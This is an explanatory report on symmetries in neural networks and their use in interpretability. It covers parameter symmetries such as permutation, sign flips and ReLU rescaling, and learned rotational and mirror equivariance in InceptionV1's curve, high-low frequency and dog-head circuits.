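# Naturally Occurring Symmetries in Neural Networks and Their Use in Interpretability

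## What a symmetry in a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units and contains many adjustable numbers, which training sets by repeated correction on examples. Interpretability researchers study the internals of a trained network to work out what it computes. In mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged, as a quarter turn leaves a square looking the same. Researchers use the word for two different properties of trained networks. Some networks contain several copies of the same detector, each rotated or mirrored relative to the others. In nearly all networks, there are also ways to change the internal numbers, sometimes drastically, without changing what the network computes.

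### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. The two activation functions that matter most in this report are ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Training changes only the weights and biases.

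A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curved edge or a dog's snout. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define the term more broadly, as a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. They call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and found circuits such as a dog-head detector that builds on detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. They offered the scheme as a speculative claim, and it fits some neurons badly. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

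### Transforming the input

Two ReLU neurons without biases receive the same image, a strip of three pixels. Neuron A has weights 2, −1, 0 and responds to brightness on the left. Neuron B has the same weights in reverse order, 0, −1, 2, and responds to brightness on the right. If the pixels have brightness values 3, 1, 0, neuron A outputs 6 − 1 = 5, while neuron B computes −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Flipping the strip to 0, 1, 3 swaps the two outputs, so neuron A gives 0 and neuron B gives 5.

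Flipping the input had the same effect as swapping the two neurons. This property is called equivariance and is usually written f(gx) = g f(x), where x is the input, f is the map from inputs to activations, and g is the transformation. The equation means that transforming the input and then computing the activations gives the same result as computing the activations and then transforming them. The transformation can act differently on inputs and activations. Here, g moves pixels on the left-hand side and relabels neurons on the right-hand side.

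Invariance is the case of equivariance where applying g to the input leaves the output unchanged, so f(gx) = f(x). A third neuron that sums the equivariant neurons A and B with equal weights is invariant to the flip, with an activation of 5 for both the original strip and the flipped one. In InceptionV1, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads similarly feed a detector that responds to either.

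Neurons A and B are a mirror pair. A neuron family is a larger set of neurons that detect the same feature under different transformations. "Mirror neurons" here are neurons that detect mirrored features. They are unrelated to the mirror neurons of neuroscience, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another act.

These transformations usually form a group. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a group as a set with a rule for combining its members that meets three conditions: the bracketing of a long combination makes no difference, one member does nothing, and every member can be undone by a member of the set. The flip and the do-nothing transformation form a group of two, since flipping twice restores the image. An equilateral triangle has a group of six symmetries, made up of three rotations (including the rotation by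 zero degrees) and three reflections.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) applied this definition to a family of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. The group consists of ten rotations, and rotating the image about a point moves the activations from one detector in the family to another. The appropriate group depends on the feature. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so a family of line detectors repeats after half a turn, while a family of curve detectors repeats only after a full turn. Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both orientation and hue, and the two interact because swapping the hues has the same effect as half a turn.

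The definition often fits only roughly. Olah and colleagues report some families of neurons that are missing a transformed version, and others whose transformations do not form a group, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head. A layer can also be equivariant without containing transformed copies of neurons. Its response to a rotation of the image may be orderly but spread across all its neurons, with no neuron a rotated version of any other.

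### Changing the weights

The other kind of symmetry, a parameter symmetry, changes the network's weights and biases and leaves the input alone. If θ is the complete list of weights and biases, a parameter symmetry is a change T such that f(Tθ, x) = f(θ, x) for every possible input x. Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser definitions, which require only the training error, or only the outputs on particular data, to stay the same. The strict definition is the useful one for interpretation, because it guarantees that no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish θ from Tθ.

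A tanh network with one hidden layer shows how this works. With n hidden neurons and a single input x, it computes

a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ) + s,

where wᵢ is the incoming weight of neuron i, bᵢ its bias, aᵢ its outgoing weight, and s a final constant. Since the order of a sum is immaterial, one may renumber the neurons in any way, provided each takes its own incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight along. This is permutation symmetry. Tanh is also an odd function: tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). So one may reverse the sign of a neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight together, and the two minus signs cancel. A neuron with w = 2, b = 1 and a = 3 contributes 3 tanh(1), about 2.28, at x = 0. With w = −2, b = −1 and a = −3 it contributes −3 tanh(−1), which is the same number.

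Three neurons can be arranged in 3! = 6 orders, and each neuron can have either sign, which gives 2³ = 8 choices of sign for each order. One function therefore has 48 different lists of weights. For n neurons the count is 2^n n!, which is 3.7 billion for ten neurons (Reed and Marks, 1999, *Neural Smithing*). In a network with several hidden layers, the counts for the layers multiply. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) showed that the reorderings and sign flips form a group, and that all the copies of a best setting lie on one sphere in the space of weights. In the small network above, they lie on one sphere because neither operation changes the sum of the squared weights.

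The count 2^n n! is exact if no neuron is redundant; otherwise it is only a lower bound. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value. If its incoming weight is zero, its output is a constant that can be moved into s. If two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 3 and 3 can become 5 and 1. In each case infinitely many settings give the same function. A network with none of these redundancies (including the case where two neurons match after a sign flip) is irreducible. Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible tanh networks of this kind compute the same function only if reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) adds that no combination of these operations, apart from doing nothing,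 brings an irreducible setting back to itself. The 48 settings are therefore all different, and no other setting gives the same function.

Sussmann's result is an example of identifiability, meaning that any two weight settings that compute the same function differ only by the known parameter symmetries. It does not hold for every activation function.

ReLU has no sign-flip symmetry, but unlike tanh it has a rescaling symmetry. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) derives this symmetry from the fact that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weight w = 2, bias b = −1 and outgoing weight a = 3 has a total of 3 at x = 2, so it contributes 3 × 3 = 9. With c = 10, the parameters become w =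 20, b = −10 and a = 0.3, the total becomes 30, and the contribution is still 0.3 × 30 = 9. The symmetry fails for c = −1 because the total becomes −3 and ReLU returns 0, so the neuron contributes 0 instead of 9.

A ReLU network has a continuous range of equivalent settings because c can be any positive number, whereas a tanh network has a finite list. A ReLU network can also have equivalent settings that no positive rescaling connects. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1. Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries, and there is not yet a complete account of them for deep ReLU networks.

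The activation function therefore determines which symmetries a layer has. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked these out in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* by finding which linear changes before the activation function have the same effect as some linear change after it. Without an activation function, any invertible linear mixing of the layer's neurons qualifies, including rotations. ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have no activation function at the relevant point, so they allow any invertible mixing.

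### Architecture, training and design

Parameter symmetries come from the architecture. They hold before training, when the weights are still random, and they hold for any two neurons in a layer, however different. A wheel detector can swap places with a fur detector as long as each keeps its weights. A mirror pair, in which neuron B has neuron A's weights in reverse order, depends instead on the values of six particular weights, and changing any one of them would break the relation. If nobody built that relation in on purpose, it came from the data and the training.

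*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured how much equivariance image classifiers learn in training, including some designed for equivariance and some not. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted ones) increased it, even in early and middle layers. Reducing the network's capacity also increased it, which suggests that equivariant features arise partly from a need to compress. Making the task itself equivariant did not increase it. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) connects equivariance to parameter symmetries. It proves that in an identifiable network whose output is equivariant, the input transformation must act on every hidden layer through that layer's own parameter symmetries, for example by permuting neurons.

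Engineers can also build equivariance in by hand, most successfully with convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, a filter, at every position in the image, so the weight between two neurons depends only on their relative position. When the image shifts, the activations shift with it, apart from some complications in layers that reduce the resolution. Olah and colleagues point out that a fully connected network, in which every neuron has its own weight for every pixel, learns the same striped edge filters repeatedly at different positions, orientations and scales. Convolution makes the copies at different positions unnecessary, but the first layer of a trained convolutional network still contains copies at other orientations, scales and hues, because the design does not supply them.

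Translation in a convolutional network is the natural comparison for learned symmetries because it satisfies f(gx) = g f(x) by construction, whatever the training data. It shows what a neuron family looks like when no member is missing and all members have the same weights, shifted in position. Group-equivariant networks, a later design, extend this to rotations or any other group the designer picks by forcing the weight between neurons a and b to equal the weight between their transformed versions. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) observes that designers rarely enforce any symmetry besides translation, which leaves open how far networks learn to represent the others without being built to.

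Olah and colleagues directly compared designed and learned equivariance. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but one early layer contained counterparts of several families that InceptionV1 had learned without these constraints, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur partings. These matching features are better evidence of a similarity between the networks than the rotated copies, which the design required, because the prediction that the features would match could have failed.

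From here on, this report covers the symmetries that come with the architecture and the copies that training produces. It uses designed equivariance only as a standard for comparison.

### What interpretation gains, and what it has to ignore

Finding a learned family reduces the work of interpreting a network. Olah and colleagues compare interpretation to reverse engineering a computer program in which the same function is written out in full many times. Once the reader notices the repetition, one explanation covers all the copies. Convolution shows how large the reduction can be, since an artificial network needs only one neuron per feature, whereas they estimate that a biological visual system has tens of thousands of copies at different positions. With learned families, however, someone first has to find the family, which can mean examining neurons one at a time, and a member with a small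 exception in its wiring will not behave exactly as the shared explanation predicts.

A parameter symmetry changes a network's weights without changing the function the network computes, so any property that it changes is arbitrary with respect to that function. A neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary in this sense, and so is the overall sign of a tanh neuron. An activation of 30 in a ReLU neuron is not evidence that the neuron is important, because the weights could be rescaled to make the activation 3 without changing the network's output.

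Symmetries also affect comparisons between whole networks. Researchers often compare networks, and brains, by the geometry of their internal activity, meaning which inputs produce similar patterns of activation and which produce different ones. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that such comparisons can be unreliable. Reordering neurons does not affect them, but multiplying a neuron's activation by ten multiplies its contribution to the similarity score by a hundred. They took small ReLU networks that solve XOR (answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on), added a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. This left the function unchanged but altered the similarity pattern so much that it resembled that of a network computing a different function.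 They also give conditions under which choosing the setting with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, but an existing network may not satisfy them.

Rotating the activations of a ReLU layer is not one of the layer's symmetries, which gives some reason to study its neurons individually. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and positive rescaling than after a random rotation, as expected if later layers can undo reordering and rescaling but not rotation. In a larger classifier, single neurons were easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, but not in versions without an activation function at the point of measurement. The researchers suggest that this may justify studying neurons individually,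 though only in layers with a suitable activation function.

The choice among equivalent weights is arbitrary for what a network computes now, but it can affect what further training produces. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) set eight identical ReLU neurons to learn a single feature. When all eight had the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they shared the feature equally. When one neuron started with a larger outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights, and the other seven with the reverse, that neuron took over the feature and the contributions of the others shrank to zero. The network computed the same function in both cases, at the start and at the end of training. The proof covers an idealised case, with normally distributed inputs and a large imbalance, but it shows that a rescaling with no effect on the output can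 determine which neuron an interpreter later finds the feature in.

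## Rotated copies of curve detectors in an image classifier

The first-layer weights of a vision network apply directly to pixels, so they can be displayed as small pictures. Researchers who did this often noticed that many of the pictures were rotated or recoloured versions of one template. In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed a similar family deeper inside InceptionV1, among neurons that respond to curves. Over 2020 and 2021 he, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh and others described that family and many more in a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*, examining individual neurons in the hidden layers and the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 was trained only to name the object in a photograph, a task many steps removed from detecting curves.

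### The families

The curve family has ten members, all in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b. Each responds, at its own orientation, to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, as Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In*. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine texture and the other side is smooth, for instance where a hummingbird's head feathers meet a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) presents them as a test of whether interpretability works on features that nobody had thought of beforehand. The researchers found them only by going through the early layers systematically.

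Like the curve detectors, the high-low frequency detectors repeat only after a 360-degree turn. Line detectors repeat after 180 degrees, and detectors for hatched textures, in which lines cross, repeat after 90.

Other families vary in colour. A colour centre-surround detector responds to one hue in the middle of its patch and the opposite hue around it, and versions for different hues occur as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Swapping the hues in a colour-contrast detector is equivalent to rotating it by half a turn, so twelve hues and twelve orientations would give 144 labels but only 72 different detectors. Olah and colleagues therefore chart the family with orientation covering 360 degrees and hue only 180. The top edge of the chart joins the bottom edge after a shift of half a turn.

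Circle detectors come in many sizes, but early layers usually detect small circles and later layers large ones. Enlarging the image therefore moves activity from one layer to another rather than reordering the neurons within a layer. There is also a smallest and a largest size, so enlargements do not form a group as rotations do. In the middle layers, rotated families become less prominent and mirror pairs, such as left-facing and right-facing dog heads, become common.

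### Rotating the image and recording the family

Ten neurons could detect different features even if the images that excite them most look alike. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Curve Detectors* by applying the definition of equivariance directly. They took ImageNet photographs that strongly excite one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all ten. As the photograph turned, the first detector's response gradually faded and the detector at the next orientation became active. Plotted against angle, each neuron's response is a bell-shaped bump centred on its preferred orientation, and the bumps follow one another around the circle. Only the photograph's orientation changes, so whatever excited the first neuron must also excite the second when it appears at the second neuron's angle.

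Photographs limit what an experimenter can vary, so the researchers also drew curves, changing orientation and curvature separately. The best of these simple drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The detectors responded most to sharp angles when the angle came closest to an arc of the right orientation, and each step of rounding the angle raised the peak response. Tightly curved arcs activated the detectors over a wider range of orientations than flatter ones, as expected, since a tight arc contains more directions and a full circle contains all of them.

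In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could also move a detector's activation by several standard deviations, an irregularity hidden by the smooth bumps. The same fragility appears as early as the second layer, so it is not specific to curves. The rotation test therefore supports a claim about the general shape of the responses, but it does not show that two detectors have the same activation for the same arc when it is rotated to match each one's orientation.

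To test whether these neurons respond only to curves, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing orientation, without seeing how strongly one detector, neuron 379, had responded to them. His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations corresponded to clear curves, weak ones to curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle, and the most negative pre-ReLU values to curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own orientation.

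The weak activations are harder to interpret. Neuron 379 is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually only weakly, so a plain count of cases gives almost no weight to the strong responses. Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each level of activation by its size, so that an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed. Tracing which parts of an image excited the neuron did reveal faint curves in many of the images without a curve label, but 45 per cent is a lot to explain this way. Because the labelling was manual, it covered only one of the ten neurons, and extending the result to the other nine relies on the rotation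 test.

Measured responses show that the ten detectors are unevenly spaced around the circle, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones opposite, rather than 36 degrees apart. Double curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations, cover some of the missing angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later recovered further curve features from mixtures of neurons. Because the spacing is uneven, rotating an image by 36 degrees moves the activity only approximately from each detector to the next, so the group of ten rotations is an idealisation of this family.

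The high-low frequency detectors passed a similar test with drawn patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other. The experimenters varied the orientation of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

### How the weights turn with the feature

In a convolutional network a connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights called a kernel, with one weight for each relative position of the two. The kernels between the early curve detectors of the fourth layer and the full curve detectors of the fifth are five positions wide and five high. (InceptionV1 in fact makes this connection in two steps with a ReLU between them. The researchers multiply the steps together and ignore the ReLU, so the kernels they display are an approximation.)

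If a family of neurons really consists of rotated copies, these kernels should show it. Let a and b be neurons in successive layers, each at a particular position, and let T be a rotation that sends each neuron to its counterpart at the new angle and position. The rule is then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The weight between two neurons depends only on their relative orientation, so rotating both by the same angle leaves it unchanged. Group-equivariant networks follow this rule by design, and Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 had learned to follow it approximately. The rule's consequences depend on whether the rotation changes the input neurons, the output neurons or both.

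**Invariant to equivariant.** The high-low frequency detectors are directional, but most of their inputs are not. In the weights from the third layer into one detector, most of the input neurons fall into two clusters, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The same two clusters appear for every detector in the family, but the spatial arrangement of the weights differs. Rotation changes only the position of the input a, so the rule requires a single kernel that rotates from one output neuron to the next.

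In a simplified version, the patch has three rows and three columns, and each cluster has activation 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere. A detector for fine texture on the left has weights of 1, 0 and −1 in every row for the fine-texture cluster, and −1, 0 and 1 for the coarse-texture cluster. If the left column has fine texture and the right column has coarse texture, the total is 3 + 3 = 6. Rotating the image by 180 degrees makes the total −6, which ReLU converts to 0. The same rotation raises the output of a second detector, whose kernels are both rotated by 180 degrees, from 0 to 6.

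The clusters might have been an artefact of sorting weights by eye, so *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. The factorisation produced two weighted groups of neurons. On drawn textures, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation had little effect on either.

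Evidence from one third-layer neuron does not favour the rival account, in which the direction comes from inputs that are already directional. The neuron is a good test case because it responds to a difference in texture between two parts of its patch. If the network had used the neuron's own direction, its weights to one of the detectors should have formed a positive stripe down the middle, along the boundary between the textures. They instead resembled the weights of an ordinary fine-texture neuron. The researchers mention the neuron as an exception that their two-group description does not fully capture.

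The reverse arrangement, an equivariant-to-invariant circuit, combines directional neurons into one that responds regardless of direction. For example, several green-purple contrast detectors at different angles feed a centre-surround detector for a green spot on purple. At the left rim of such a spot, purple lies to the left of green, and at the top rim, purple lies above green. Each contrast detector therefore has positive weights to the spot detector at the part of the rim where its own arrangement of colours occurs. When the image rotates, each piece of the rim moves to where a different contrast detector responds to it with the same weight, so the total stays the same. In the rule, T now leaves b unchanged, so the kernels from the different inputs are rotated copies of one another. The weights form the same pattern as for the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

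Curve detectors combine into circle detectors in this way at several sizes. Detectors for small curves in the third layer feed a detector for small circles in the fourth, and detectors for large curves in the fifth layer feed a detector for large circles in the sixth. The whole circuit therefore has scaled copies, each in its own pair of layers.

Early curve detectors feeding later ones form an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, in which both families consist of rotated copies and the weights depend on the angle between the two neurons' orientations. When the orientations match, the kernel has strong positive weights along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron thus sums evidence for short curve segments with the right orientation at each point along a longer curve. An early detector at the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc. When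 the orientations are close but not equal, Olah and colleagues often found stronger positive weights at the end of the arc that better fits the early detector.

To display the pattern, Olah's group chose four orientations 90 degrees apart, which gives a table of sixteen kernels. The four kernels on the diagonal, where the orientations match, are excitatory, and the rest are inhibitory. The arc of weights turns by 90 degrees at each step down the diagonal. The group picked neurons with clean weights and even spacing, so the table shows the symmetry more clearly than the average pair of curve detectors would.

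A circuit's type can also depend on the transformation. Colour contrasts across a line excite line detectors, whatever the hues, and colour changes along the line inhibit them. Rotating the image changes which colour-contrast detectors and which line detectors respond, but changing the hues affects only the colour-contrast detectors. High-low frequency detectors feed neurons for object boundaries in a similar way. Eight of the twenty fifth-layer neurons most strongly connected to these detectors help detect boundaries. These eight respond roughly equally whichever side has the fine texture, so a family that repeats after 360 degrees feeds one that repeats after 180 degrees.

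The same structure occurs outside InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found families of high-low frequency detectors covering all orientations in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, three classifiers with different designs. The families always appeared between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. Factorising the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency group. InceptionV1 has a narrow stage between the relevant layers that could have produced this split by itself, but the split also appears in networks without one. For curve detectors, *Zoom In* gives examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 but calls the evidence anecdotal.

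### From a hundred kernels to ten

We can count the saving from the rule in an idealised case with ten early and ten late orientations, both in steps of 36 degrees. We number the orientations 0 to 9 and write K(i, j) for the kernel from early orientation i to late orientation j. There are 10 × 10 = 100 such kernels with 25 weights each, or 2,500 weights in total.

Turning everything by one step raises both i and j by one and turns the kernel by 36 degrees. Writing R for that turn,

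K(i + 1, j + 1) = R K(i, j), and therefore K(i, j) = Rⁱ K(0, j − i),

where j − i is counted round the circle, so that 9 is followed by 0. The kernel K(3, 5), for example, is K(0, 2) turned by three steps, or 108 degrees. K(8, 1) is K(0, 3) turned by 288 degrees, because orientation 1 lies three steps beyond orientation 8. Only the difference between the two orientations matters, and it takes ten values. Ten kernels, or 250 numbers, determine all hundred. In the two simpler types of circuit, where only one side turns, ten kernels reduce to one.

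The network can follow this rule only approximately. A square grid of weights maps onto itself after a quarter turn but not after a turn of 36 degrees, so the rotated kernel has to be approximated on the grid. The spacing is also inexact. Ten evenly spaced orientations differ by multiples of 36 degrees, so the four late detectors in the display above could not be exactly 90 degrees apart if the family were evenly spaced. Individual neurons may also have small exceptions in their wiring, and Olah and colleagues show the match between kernels in pictures but do not quantify it. The ten kernels are therefore a first description, and anyone who uses it still has to check the full hundred for departures.

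The count also excludes the work of finding and verifying the family. Cammarata's group expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, which they consider usual for a family of neurons. They spent the months working out the details and ruling out other explanations.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Someone who understands a circuit should be able to build it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight of a small network by hand, without training, following the construction they had found in InceptionV1. Gabor filters, small striped patterns that detect edges, combine into rudimentary lines. These combine into full lines and early curves, which together form the final curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape being built, and each shape comes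 in several rotated copies.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the series in his *Alignment Newsletter*, writes that the curve circuit involves around 50,000 parameters and that the author who set the artificial weights did so without looking at the original ones. Shah says equivariance reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. He does not derive this figure, and ten rotations alone give only a factor of ten, so the rest must come from other regularities in the weights.

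On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial detectors responded approximately as the natural ones do. This is good evidence that the rotated kernels in the description are enough to detect clean curves, since a missing step would have made the detectors fail. The comparison is less informative about photographs. Shah notes that the artificial network, unlike InceptionV1, did not handle varied colours and textures, so some of InceptionV1's weights must compute something that the reconstruction omits. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights in the natural circuit whose role the researchers did not understand, so it remains unclear how much else the circuit computes.

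### Forcing the symmetry

The network that Olah's group trained with half its neurons forced into 16 rotated copies provides another check. Its layer corresponding to mixed3b contained counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors, as well as detectors for divots, which are sharp curves that stick out. Olah and colleagues worried that qualitative research like theirs makes it easy to fool oneself, but a family that existed only in their sorting of the neurons would not be expected to reappear in a separately trained network.

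The comparison covers only the appearance of the features, not the circuits behind them. The network was also very inaccurate. Its development of these families suggests that they form easily, but does not show that a good classifier would keep them if its designers enforced the rotations exactly. InceptionV1, which has no such constraint, was much more accurate with ten unevenly spaced curve detectors than this network was with sixteen perfect copies, but the lack of tuning makes it impossible to conclude which arrangement is better.

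Olah and colleagues nevertheless hope to use networks with built-in symmetries for interpretation. They estimate that the vast majority of early features vary by rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. Their own model enforced only rotation, but they suggest that building in all three could make early vision another ten times simpler to study, because researchers would not need to search for the families of related features.

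## Left- and right-facing dog-head detectors

In the middle layers of InceptionV1, where many neurons detect parts of objects, mirror pairs replace rotated families. This is probably because a curve can appear at any angle in a photograph, whereas a dog's head is usually upright but may face either side. Olah and colleagues observed the change but did not test a cause. A detector for upside-down dog heads would rarely be active, so it would do little to reduce errors in training. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads are both useful, and the correct label is the same either way. Randomly flipping the training photographs also makes the two directions equally common, and many ImageNet classifiers are trained this way, as Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual Chirality*.

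The mirror image of a plain arc is the same arc at another angle, so a family of rotated curve detectors already covers its own mirror images. But no rotation turns an S into a mirrored S. Similarly, a dog's head is roughly symmetric in three dimensions, but only a reflection turns a picture of its left profile into one of its right profile. The mirror pairs that Olah and colleagues show include detectors for dog snouts, S-curves and a human beside an animal.

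One neuron in the human-animal pair responds to a human on the left and an animal on the right, and its partner responds to the reverse. Detectors for humans have positive weights to each neuron on the side where the human should be, and negative weights on the other side. The remaining inputs, mainly dog detectors, have the opposite pattern. Flipping one neuron's kernels left to right approximately gives the kernels of the other. The high-low frequency detectors have the same invariant-to-equivariant arrangement, but with a rotation instead of a flip.

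### Two pathways for dog heads

ImageNet contains about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog features. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four successive layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. For three layers the circuit has two parallel pathways, one for left-facing features and the other for their mirror images. A detector excites the next detector in its own pathway and inhibits the corresponding one in the other pathway. Evidence for a left-facing head therefore counts as evidence against a right-facing one, which sharpens the contrast at every step.

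The pathways include neurons for a head with a neck. A left-facing animal has its head to the left of its neck, and the left-facing head detector excites the neuron for that arrangement only on the left. The right-facing head detector excites the mirrored neuron only on the right.

Finally, some neurons receive excitation from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". The two regions of excitatory weights extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads fall on the same point. This requires a left-facing head to be centred to the right of that point and a right-facing head to the left of it.

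A simpler neuron could respond to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its patch of the image, which would let it detect heads facing either direction without separate pathways. However, it would also respond to those parts jumbled into impossible positions. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate solution. The separation between the pathways is incomplete, because parts of heads also influence the later detectors through more direct routes that bypass both.

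### Evidence for the circuit

The researchers used the weights to infer the excitation within each pathway, the inhibition between the pathways, the placement of the head beside the neck and the final union. As with the curve detectors, they multiplied the weights of pairs of consecutive steps and ignored the ReLU between them.

To interpret the weights, the researchers needed to know what the neurons detect, and they used images to find out. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah uses neuron 409 of layer mixed4b as an example. The photographs that activate it contain dog heads, but the same photographs might also activate a snout detector with a large field of view, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. Olah's group therefore used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. The resulting image combined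 a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which counts against both alternatives. *Zoom In* mentions that a three-dimensional model could supply dog heads at controlled angles, but adds that such tests take a lot of effort for complex features.

The talk also reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is stronger evidence than reading the weights, because it shows that the classification depends on the neuron. But Olah describes the effect only for right-facing animals. If removing the neuron impaired classification of left-facing animals equally, the result would not show that the neuron is specific to one direction. The experiment also does not test the inhibition between the pathways. Testing that would require setting the negative weights to zero and measuring whether the network confuses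 the two directions more often. *Zoom In* includes a plan to test its account by editing weights in a later article.

### Sum and difference

The effect of mutual inhibition is easiest to calculate for one mirror pair feeding another, with position left out. Let x_L and x_R be the activations of the left-facing and right-facing detectors in one layer, and y_L and y_R the totals in the next layer before ReLU. Four weights connect the pairs. If flipping the image only swaps the members of each pair, the weight from left to left must equal the weight from right to right. We can call both of these a. The two crossing weights must also be equal, and we can call them b:

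y_L = a x_L + b x_R
y_R = b x_L + a x_R

The weight matrix has rows (a, b) and (b, a), so two numbers replace four. Adding the equations, and then subtracting them, gives

y_L + y_R = (a + b)(x_L + x_R)
y_L − y_R = (a − b)(x_L − x_R)

The sum measures how strongly the pair responds to a head in either direction, and the difference measures which way the head faces. A flip leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference. The sum and the difference are each multiplied by their own factor, and neither affects the other.

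If a = 1 and b = −0.6 (illustrative values, not measurements from InceptionV1), the sum is scaled by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the difference by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Inputs of 3 and 1 then give totals of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and −1.8 + 1 = −0.8, so the sum falls from 4 to 1.6 and the difference rises from 2 to 3.2. The block therefore strengthens information about facing direction relative to information about whether a head is present. With b = 0.6, the two factors would swap. A neuron that responds to either direction weights both detectors equally, so it receives only the sum.

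ReLU breaks this separation because it acts on each neuron separately, not on sums and differences. It turns the totals 2.4 and −0.8 into 2.4 and 0, which raises the sum from 1.6 to 2.4 and lowers the difference from 3.2 to 2.4. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) builds image classifiers out of sums and differences, and handles the same problem by converting these back to left and right values, applying the activation function, and converting the results again. The extra work is small compared with the saving in the linear layers. If n pairs feed n pairs, the full matrix has 4n² entries, whereas the sums and the differences need only n² each, which halves the arithmetic. As the networks grew larger, their accuracy on ImageNet matched or exceeded that of ordinary versions. An exact flip symmetry therefore need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, although this does not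 show that InceptionV1 has one.

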